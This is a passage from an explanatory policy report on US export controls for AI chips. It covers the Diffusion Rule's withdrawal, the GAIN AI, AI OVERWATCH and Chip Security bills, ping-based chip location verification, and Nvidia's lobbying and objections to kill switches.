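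Huawei probably could not have replaced Nvidia abroad in 2025 because it still had a large shortage to fill at home, given China's small share of the world's AI computing power. The argument that buyers would turn to Huawei is stronger over a longer period. The caps ran to the end of 2027, and a government that doubted its American supply might have started planning around Chinese chips well before Huawei could deliver them in quantity. BIS accepted this kind of reasoning for AI models, leaving weaker ones uncontrolled because foreign developers already offered them. It evidently judged that no foreign supplier could yet offer large clusters of chips on the same terms.

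### The withdrawal and what came after

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The first two reasons are close to Nvidia's objections to the rule. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the under secretary who ran BIS, who promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing AI technology with trusted countries and keeping it from adversaries.

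No single rule took its place. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued the same day, on chips used to train AI models, preventing diversion, and how US export rules apply to advanced Chinese chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the result as more checking for companies and an opening to countries the old rule would have limited. Suppliers no longer faced the caps, but they had more responsibility for knowing their customers.

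An executive order in July 2025 set up a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology (Federal Register, 2025). In early 2026 the Commerce Department briefly revived the idea of a worldwide licence, drafting a rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country. The draft would also have required foreign companies to invest in the United States, Tom's Hardware reported. The department withdrew it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

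In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. Non-enforcement had opened a gap in the licence requirements, and a source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had passed through it, according to Quartz (2026). An Nvidia official said the guidance BIS issued to close the gap changed nothing for the company, because Commerce had already told it by letter that it needed licences.

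*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a new interim final rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, effective November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the new rule restored the older licence requirements and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. American companies can still send chips to their own operations in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. BIS has therefore dropped the Diffusion Rule's caps but kept its scrutiny of end users.

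### Security terms in the Gulf deals

The Gulf states were among the countries with the most to lose from the caps, because they were planning some of the world's largest data centres. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips. Either company's full allowance would exceed the old cap for a whole country, which 35,000 chips would reach if each were about 1.4 times as powerful as an H100. The Blackwell chips are well above that level. The department made its approval conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which it described only in general terms.

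Nvidia welcomed both the end of the Diffusion Rule and the Gulf business. Huang announced a first sale to Humain in Riyadh in May 2025, on the day BIS said it would rescind the rule. The US government set the terms of the Gulf deals, the buyers had to meet them, and Nvidia would have lost the orders if the approvals had failed. The deals show that Nvidia will sell under security duties of this kind when they open a market, but not that it would have asked for them, since a company that disliked the duties could still have accepted them for the revenue.

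## The GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act: American buyers first and limits on sales to China

In the Gulf, Nvidia won customers by selling on terms set by the US government. China was harder, because the government had already barred Nvidia from selling its best chips there and many in Congress wanted tighter limits. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have let chipmakers sell to China only after American customers had had a chance to buy. The AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026 would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress time to block licences for other chips. Nvidia fought both bills, although Huang now says America should get the best chips first.

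### What a seller would have had to certify

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act in September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. In the text printed in the Congressional Record, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the senators asserted that demand for advanced AI chips far exceeded supply, and that Americans were waiting many months for chips while US companies sold them to countries under an American arms embargo.

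The Senate passed a defence bill containing the measure in October. In November, Banks, Warren and four colleagues introduced a revised version as a separate bill, the U.S. Congress's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It covered data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, along with weaker chips that had a lot of computing power for their area or moved data quickly. The data-speed criterion mattered most to Nvidia because it covered the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within earlier limits. The H20 has a TPP of only about 2,400, but it reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, above the bill's threshold of 1,400.

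Selling such a chip to a company based in a "country of concern", or owned by one, would have required an export licence. About two dozen countries, including China, were on the list. The seller would have had to certify that Americans had been free to buy the chips first, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that it was not giving foreign buyers a better deal. It would also have had to certify that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog, or cutting critical production capacity for American customers, over the next 12 months. BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certification.

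A backlog meant a documented American order, with a quantity, price and delivery date, that the seller had not filled or could not fill within "commercially standard" lead times. A startup's inquiry about availability wouldn't count, nor would an order that was on a normal schedule, even if that schedule was nine months.

### One order under the bill

Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants to buy 10,000 H200s at $30,000 each, a $300 million order. Nvidia publishes a notice offering the chips to Americans. The notice doesn't have to reveal the Chinese company's name, the price or the delivery dates, because the November bill protected commercially sensitive information. American companies then have 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips.

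On the last day, an American startup asks for 2,000 chips. Nvidia has to prefer it to the Chinese company, as long as the startup takes real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. If the startup pays $30,000 a chip, Nvidia receives the same $60 million. The September amendment and the House version of the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) both required the American buyer to accept the terms on offer. If two startups want the same chips, Nvidia chooses between them, because the bill barred officials from doing so.

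Six weeks after publishing its notice, Nvidia applies for a licence to export the other 8,000 chips. It has to certify that no American order is overdue, either for the H200 or for a comparable chip that depends on similar production. If even one American cloud company is still waiting for 500 overdue Blackwell chips, and BIS considers Blackwell comparable, Nvidia can't sign and BIS has to refuse the licence for all 8,000. If nothing is overdue and Nvidia foresees no trouble for a year, it signs, and BIS decides whether to approve the sale.

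So the right of first refusal would have cost Nvidia a few weeks, while the backlog certificate could have cost it the order.

### Were American customers going without?

In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*, an Nvidia spokesperson said, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world." The company argued that the GAIN AI Act addressed a nonexistent problem and would restrict competition in every industry that uses mainstream chips. In a second statement, it compared the bill to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it attributed to "doomer science fiction", and said its foreign sales also expanded the market for American businesses.

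Supporters of the bill disputed the central claim. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told reporters that chips were scarce worldwide, so every advanced chip sold abroad was one that Americans could not use. Huang had seemed to agree when he said on an earnings call that "everything is sold out". Nvidia later distinguished chip sales from cloud rentals, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. A startup may indeed find nothing to rent while Nvidia still has chips to sell, but a cloud company that has rented out all its chips will usually want to order more.

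Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Transformer that there had been many would-be buyers for every chip TSMC had been able to make for Nvidia since 2022. If he was right, any chip sold to China would have left another customer without one. The technology analyst Paul Triolo thought the long waits might be normal for such complicated products. If so, many of the Americans whom Banks and Warren described as waiting would not have counted as a backlog under the bill's definition.

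Nvidia also made the narrower claim that selling H20s had no effect on its supply of other products. This is easy to accept for H20s it had already made but harder to accept for new ones. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund pointed out that new H20s contain the same components as the chips Nvidia sells to Americans and come from the same factories. Nvidia could have used that capacity for Blackwell chips.

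Nvidia's best evidence came from its customers. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, who said in October 2025 that the company had mainly been short of space or power, not processors. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also suggested that power was the bottleneck, but thought chips might become the bottleneck later. A company without the space or power to run more chips loses little when Nvidia sells them to China instead. But these two companies are among the largest buyers, so their experience is weak evidence about a startup or a university trying to buy a few hundred chips.

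### Delay, prices and the meaning of "backlog"

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, took the opposite side from Allen. Howell denied that there was a shortage, citing White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Howell also called the bill protectionism, since it would have rationed chips such as the H20 that China was otherwise free to buy. That is a fair description, because the bill's sponsors wanted Americans to have priority in the market whether or not a chip was dangerous. Whether that is a good reason for an export control is a separate question from whether Nvidia's American customers needed the help.

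Howell's claim that licensing paperwork would slow deliveries to Americans as well as foreigners is less convincing, because sales within the United States did not need a licence. The argument about lost revenue is more convincing, because chipmakers fund research partly from foreign sales, and a rule that reduced those sales would leave them less to spend on it.

Brookings argued mainly that a Chinese company has less reason to negotiate seriously or offer a high price if it knows an American buyer can take over its deal at the last minute. This effect is probably small for a standard product with many willing buyers and a known price. Brookings also warned that public notices of pending sales would give foreign competitors useful information. The November bill let sellers keep customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules and prices out of the notice, but Huawei could still learn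 from it that a large sale was coming.

The commentary's strongest criticism is that "backlog" was vague, because nobody had settled what a "commercially standard" lead time was. A chipmaker also depends on factories it doesn't own. If a problem at TSMC delayed American orders six months after a sale to China, officials could easily conclude that Nvidia should have foreseen it. The bill called for penalties for misrepresentation, so a wrong forecast could have led to an investigation. The vagueness could also have helped Nvidia, since under a generous enough definition of normal waiting times, almost no delay would count as a backlog.

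The power shortage complicates the critics' argument. If American companies could not use more chips, they would not be placing orders that Nvidia failed to fill, so Nvidia could have signed the certificate, and the bill, though unnecessary, would have been fairly harmless.

### Why fight a duty that should cost little?

If American customers already come first, a law requiring this should cost little to obey. In a well-supplied market, few Americans would answer Nvidia's notices and no orders would be overdue, so the main cost would come from a delay of three to six weeks. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a six-week delay to a $300 million order would cost about $3.5 million, or just over 1% of the order's value.

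In a shortage, a chipmaker could not sign the certificate, but its immediate loss looks modest because the Americans in the queue would buy the chips. With or without a shortage, a company that cared only about this year's revenue from chips such as the H200 would have had little reason to fight the bill.

The H20 is an exception, because American companies could buy better chips and had little use for it. Yet an overdue American order for Blackwell chips could have blocked H20 sales to China if officials treated the two as comparable, leaving Nvidia with chips that it could not sell to China and that nobody else wanted. This could have happened often only if Americans really were waiting for chips, which Nvidia denied.

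Nvidia may also have been thinking about future sales. Selling to an American startup replaces the revenue from a lost Chinese sale, but the Chinese customer may adapt its software to Huawei's chips and never come back. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a similar argument about the country as a whole. He wanted the world to run on American technology and thought delays in Washington helped Huawei.

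Nvidia may also have been worried about precedent. One worldwide licensing system had just ended, and in its statements Nvidia treated the GAIN AI Act as an attempt to bring it back. The company had some grounds for this. The September amendment would have required licences for exports to many countries outside the main groups of US partners, with no exemption for gaming cards. It would also have made sellers publish the price and quantity of each planned sale to a country of concern.

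By November the senators had removed or narrowed all of these features. Their new bill required licences only for countries of concern, exempted chips not meant for data centres and protected confidential terms. It also let approved American cloud companies send chips to most other countries without a licence, which would have helped Nvidia's largest customers expand abroad. TTNews reported in *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* that in December Nvidia was still arguing that the measure would restrict global competition and was unnecessary. The negotiators may have been working from the Senate's October text instead of the newer bill. Still, sales to China were the main business that the revised bill threatened, so Nvidia's continued opposition suggests that it cared most about them. Nvidia may also have been concerned about precedent and legal risk.

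### The defence bill of 2025 and the price of access

In early December 2025, negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final NDAA for 2026. The House draft had no equivalent measure. Huang spoke to reporters that week outside the office of Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. TTNews called the outcome a major win for Nvidia, but the White House had also lobbied against the measure, so nobody can tell how much Nvidia influenced the result. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, had supported the bill.

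A few days later, on December 8, Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the conditions in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter had to certify, with supporting data, that its sales to China would not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. For any given chip, it could ship to China no more than half the number it had shipped to customers in the United States. It also had to list certain remote users, including any based in China, and make sure that the buyer screened its own customers.

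The Office of Senator Jim Banks says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the H200 rule adopted the core principles of the GAIN AI Act. The claim serves Banks's interests, but it is largely right about supply. To get its H200 licences, Nvidia must have either signed the supply certificate or committed to sign it before shipping. The company had spent the previous autumn fighting a similar certificate.

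The H200 rule had no public notice or right of first refusal, and BIS could change it more easily than Congress can change a law. More importantly, Nvidia stood to gain from the rule because it allowed, with a condition, sales that had been prohibited. The GAIN AI Act would have added a condition to sales that Nvidia hoped to make anyway.

Nvidia and AMD had already agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain weaker chips in China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. For Nvidia's H200 and its AMD equivalent, the MI325X, the charge rose to 25%, collected through the import tariff on chips brought into the US for inspection. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) notes that critics have questioned whether even the tariff is legal.

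Both chipmakers agreed because they would earn more by selling under these conditions than by not selling at all. Nvidia keeps $18,000 of the $22,500 profit on a $30,000 chip if it pays the government 15% of the price, and $15,000 if it pays 25%. The H20 sold for less, but a sale at any price is still profitable as long as the government's share is smaller than the profit margin.

Nvidia's willingness to pay the 25% charge may also support its claim that Americans were not going without chips. If an American customer would have paid $30,000 for the same chip, or for another made with the same capacity, Nvidia would give up $7,500 by sending it to China. It would do that only if it valued the Chinese market for more than the immediate profit, or expected Chinese buyers to cover the charge. If neither was true, paying the charge suggests that Nvidia did not expect to sell all its chips elsewhere.

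However, a revenue share places a condition only on the seller. It shows what chipmakers will pay to reach a market, but it is not evidence that they would refuse a customer there because of how it behaved.

### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act less than two weeks after Trump's H200 announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes it as an attempt to give Congress the kind of say over chips that it has over arms sales. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. Banks and Warren introduced the Senate version in April, and Banks got the measure into the Senate's draft of the NDAA for 2027 in July.

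The Senate version, the U.S. Congress's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), divides chips into two groups. BIS would have to refuse every licence to sell the stronger group to companies based in China, Russia and several other countries. This group includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which covers Nvidia's Blackwell B200 (about 36,000) but not its H200 (about 15,800). It also includes any chip that went on the market after January 1, 2026 and has a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia could therefore apply to sell the H200 in China, but not a new chip with the same performance. This is meant to stop companies designing chips to fit just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20.

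For the weaker group, BIS would send two congressional committees a copy of each application and proposed licence, naming the customer and the number of chips, at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in summer. Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking the sale, but the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Khawam points out that Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions under it and have never stopped a sale.

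Delay and publicity would probably matter more than the vote. For arms sales, the State Department usually tells congressional committees about a deal 20 to 40 days before formal notice, and it generally delays that notice if a senior member objects. If BIS adopted the same practice, a chip sale could wait two months or more, and a single committee chairman could hold it up.

Like the GAIN AI Act, the bill is meant to protect American supply, but it makes the government responsible for doing so. The seller would no longer have to forecast its own backlog, though BIS would presumably ask it for the figures.

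| Measure | What somebody must certify about American supply | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act, November 2025 | Americans could buy first, none has an overdue order, and the seller foresees no backlog for a year | The seller, to BIS |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity, and China gets at most half as many of the chip as US customers | The seller, to BIS |
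| AI OVERWATCH Act, as Banks's office described it in July 2026 | Exports will not undermine American supply or divert factory capacity | The Commerce Department, to Congress |

The April bill would also have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race against China. Banks's office says the version in the Senate's defence bill would extend Trump's ban on sales of the most advanced chips by 18 months.

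The administration already refuses to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would take away few sales at first. But Nvidia would lose the chance to change the administration's mind, and Nvidia has gained from policy changes before. The government banned the H20 in April 2025, reversed itself within months, and then approved the far stronger H200 in December. If Nvidia thought it had a 10% chance of winning approval for Blackwell sales over the next 18 months, and that those sales would bring $20 billion in profit, the ban would cost it $2 billion in expected profit.

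### The fight over the 2027 defence bill

Huang publicly opposed the bill in January 2026. Shortly before the House committee voted, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days, using similar phrases and, in two posts, the same typo. Mast accused Huang and what he called Nvidia's "paid minions" of fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies. The publication *Model Republic* found that several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm but did not identify who had paid for the campaign. Khawam writes that Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to the campaign, and the posts are not evidence of the company's views.

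*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the two companies lobbied the administration to remove or soften the defence bill's China provisions. Companies protecting their sales would be expected to ask for either, since even a shorter ban or looser review would save some of those sales. Warren pressed Trump to promise that Huang would not be at the negotiating table.

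The lobbying had not worked by early December. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act in the defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act on tracking and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment.

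According to Faisal, the agreed terms bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. They also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. On December 4, the AI OVERWATCH Act was close to becoming law, but the leaders had yet to publish the merged bill, both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump still had to sign it.

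Nvidia now has less to lose in China than when it fought the GAIN AI Act. It has stopped selling H200s there under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. In its latest quarter it still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips, equal to about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Its continued lobbying seems more like an effort to keep the market open for later than a defence of current sales.

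### Huang's return and what he now supports

Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 but was back in the post by December 3, when he testified before Scott's committee. While he was out of the job, Trump called him twice and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The senators asked about smuggled chips, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, and what *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) calls an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence.

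Huang told the committee that he had never given the executive confidential information or believed the executive worked for Chinese intelligence. He conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them there. When Warren accused him of lying about diversion, he answered, "It was not a lie" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A Justice Department official has said there was no evidence of wrongdoing.

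The hearing also raised the question of whether Huang had changed his mind about giving American buyers priority. His written statement had listed three principles: American chips should go to Americans first, the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and open models are important to the country's freedom to innovate. He did not name a bill, and he added that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply with whatever the government decided.

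Banks took this as a reversal. He told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to make him abandon his bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" According to Faisal, Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. That reply doesn't establish whether he supports the GAIN AI Act or why Nvidia fought it.

The principle is not much of a change. Nvidia claimed in 2025 that American customers already came first, so Huang could have endorsed the same principle then while opposing the bill. Endorsing it also doesn't commit him to supporting the AI OVERWATCH Act. The act would forbid a company from selling Blackwell chips to China even after it had filled every American order, although such sales would respect American priority and also spread American technology.

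In his written statement, he neither told the senators that Nvidia would accept a law guaranteeing American buyers priority nor offered to write such a guarantee into its own sales terms. Either would have been a change in his position. He gave the statement on the day Scott cleared the way for the new limits.

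## The Chip Security Act: tracking chips after they are sold

Limits on sales to China achieve little if smugglers can bring the chips in from elsewhere. Huang conceded at the December hearing that this happens. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group tied to the Center for AI Safety, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. The bill would require a way to check whether anyone has diverted an exported AI chip. Nvidia could still sell to any lawful buyer, so lost sales explain the industry's opposition to this bill less easily than its opposition to caps and bans.

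### What the bill first required

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the bill on May 8, 2025. A bipartisan group of eight House members followed a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Cotton's version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, meaning technical checks that a chip is in the country or site where it is supposed to be. Every advanced chip would have needed it before being exported or passed on abroad. Commerce could have required only techniques that were feasible on the day the bill became law.

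The bill would also have required companies with export licences to tell BIS promptly if they got credible information that a chip was not at the licensed location, that a different user had it, or that somebody had tampered with it. This rule would not have required them to look for lost chips, but the location checks would have given them far more to report.

Commerce and the Defense Department were then to study further mechanisms within a year, including "workload verification methods" (checks on what a chip is computing) and ways to change how an illicitly acquired chip functions. They had to estimate costs, effects on performance and the risk of new security holes. Commerce would then have had two years to require any mechanism it judged appropriate. Unlike a location check, a workload check might have shown that someone was training a very large model, which a supplier would need to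 know to enforce some safety conditions.

### How the bill changed

Lawmakers soon loosened the text. A proposed replacement dated July 15, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), extended the deadline to a year and let exporters use audits or company certifications instead of electronic checks. By the end of August, a House amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required only a mechanism that "permits location verification".

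By December 4, congressional leaders had not published the wording agreed for the 2027 defence bill. In June, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a detailed version as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The negotiators may have changed it since.

| Subject | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
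|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or another that Commerce names |
| Accepted methods | Not specified | On-site audits, attestations by a trusted company, electronic location checks, or others that Commerce accepts |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year, after a public assessment |
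| Reports to BIS | Required when a licence holder has credible information of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require them when a check fails to confirm that a chip is not diverted |
| Further mechanisms | Study within a year, including workload checks and changes to how smuggled chips function; Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Study within two years, with neither of those on the list; Commerce may require improvements |
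| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Commerce is not directed to require them |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the rule harms US competitiveness and national security, and other export powers can't deal with foreign rivals' chips |

Most of these changes helped the industry. An American cloud company that keeps secure control of its chips abroad could comply by attesting that it still has them all, without installing anything new. The June text also exempts chips inside the United States, chips not meant for data centres, and manufacturers such as TSMC that don't design the chips they make.

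Other changes went the opposite way. The Senate bill required only licence holders to supply information for the government's record of each chip's location and user. The June text let Commerce demand it from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. The optional reporting rule could also produce more reports than the original, because an unanswered check may only mean that a data centre has lost its connection. To allow for this, the text gives companies a reasonable time to make repairs before they have to report.

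Some people who want tracking think the bill is now too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, when useful inspections have to be random or made at very short notice. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also suspects that lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines. The dates fit that suspicion, but lawmakers could also have decided for themselves that 180 days was too short.

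### Finding a chip by signal delay

The main electronic method is ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known place sends a request to the chip, the chip sends back a reply signed with a cryptographic key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature identifies the chip, and the response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space but only about 200 in the glass of an optical fibre. The signal has to go out and come back, so the greatest possible distance is half of what it could cover in the time:

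maximum distance in km = 200 × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore places the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, 300 km away, but not in Shenzhen, 2,600 km away, because a round trip to Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds.

The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance implied by its reply time. Cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays, so a chip 300 km away may take 8 milliseconds to answer instead of 3. A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. Several servers can narrow down the location, because the reply time to each one limits the chip to a circle on the map, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

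Each unexplained millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the possible distance, so accuracy depends on how well the operator understands the network. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, says the location is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, or about a third of a millisecond, according to a Tech Times article cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund's figure is about 50 miles. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes a less precise system that would identify only the country.

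With an error of 20 miles, signal delay can distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but it can't distinguish neighbouring data centres, or reliably tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait. It therefore often can't establish whether a chip is at its licensed location, which was the test in the Senate bill. The test in the June text is whether the chip has gone to a forbidden country, which is much easier to determine.

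Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay where they are supposed to be, so the check would find nothing wrong. The Tech Times article adds that a well-resourced adversary might fake a chip's location. The checks would therefore make smuggling harder and riskier but would not end it, and they would work best alongside audits and sales records.

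### Nvidia's case against backdoors

Nvidia set out its objections in August 2025, in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. The slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, a kill switch lets somebody disable it remotely, and spyware collects information without the owner's consent. Reber argued that no secret control is safe, because a hacker who finds it can use it too. A kill switch common to every Nvidia chip would be a single point of failure for hospitals, banks and anyone else who relied on the chips.

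Reber compared such controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for law enforcement to read private messages. The US government dropped it after a backlash from security experts and privacy advocates. Reber also rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can locate or wipe remotely, because those features are optional. He said that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors," a line that the CAIS Action Fund quotes against Nvidia.

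The argument is strong against kill switches. An attacker who took control of one could shut down data centres around the world, which is a large risk to take to disable some smuggled chips. The argument is weaker against a location check that only returns a signed reply, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* applies it there too. American agencies buy the same chips as foreign customers, so an enemy that learned to exploit the mechanism might locate sensitive government systems or even attack them. The seriousness of this risk depends on the method. An audit adds no code to the chip, and the June text exempts chips in the United States, whose owners might not need to install the software.

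Nvidia also had an urgent commercial reason to say that its chips contained no such controls. On July 31, a few days before the post, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether the H20 had backdoors. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. If Chinese officials believed that the US government could track or disable the chips, they could tell Chinese companies to buy from Huawei instead.

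A location check would not have exposed wrongdoing by a Chinese customer with a licensed H20, since the chip was allowed to be in China. The fear was that the check would come with other controls or lead to them. Nvidia could hardly reassure Beijing while supporting a bill that told the US government to study ways of changing how chips function. Reber's post may well have expressed his honest view as a security engineer, but it was also what Nvidia needed to tell Beijing that week.

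### Three objections that the slogan combines

A chipmaker can object to remote shutdown, to any built-in tracking, or to tracking that the law requires. These are separate objections, and Nvidia's slogan covers the first two. The bill's history and Nvidia's own products help show how much each objection matters.

The Senate's 2025 bill ordered a study that could have led to a remote kill switch, though the bill did not require one. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who later cosponsored the act, originally wanted to go further. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* describes his plan, which would have tracked chips and stopped unlicensed ones from starting up.

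The June text goes a long way towards meeting this objection, though not as far as supporters claim. The relevant clause means only that Congress is not directing Commerce to require kill switches, or to require physical changes to chips for location checks. The CAIS Action Fund is therefore wrong to write that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The same text lets Commerce require stronger mechanisms later and leaves its other export powers intact. If Nvidia mainly fears remote shutdown, it could ask for a simple amendment prohibiting kill switches outright.

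It also has some reason to fear the bill that would come next. Foster plans to introduce stricter legislation in the new year, requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip can connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That would bring back much of the control that the June text leaves out. A company could accept the present bill's audits and pings and still oppose it to keep Congress from passing the stricter one.

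It is harder to say that Nvidia objects to all built-in tracking, because it promotes tools that data-centre operators already use to collect detailed readings from each GPU, including its temperature and power use. The CAIS Action Fund argues that power readings are more intrusive than an approximate location, because they can reveal when a company is training a model. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses a similar system to track its own AI chips across its data centres and protect them from theft. So at least one supplier seems to have adopted tracking without a law requiring it, but for chips it controls itself, where it had no customers who might object.

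The remaining objection is that the checks would be compulsory, and only making the bill voluntary could remove it. Under the June text, breaking the rules would count as an export-control violation. Commerce would choose the acceptable methods and could vary them by region and company. Buyers would know that Washington had ordered the checks, which might worry them more than the same checks in a contract with Nvidia.

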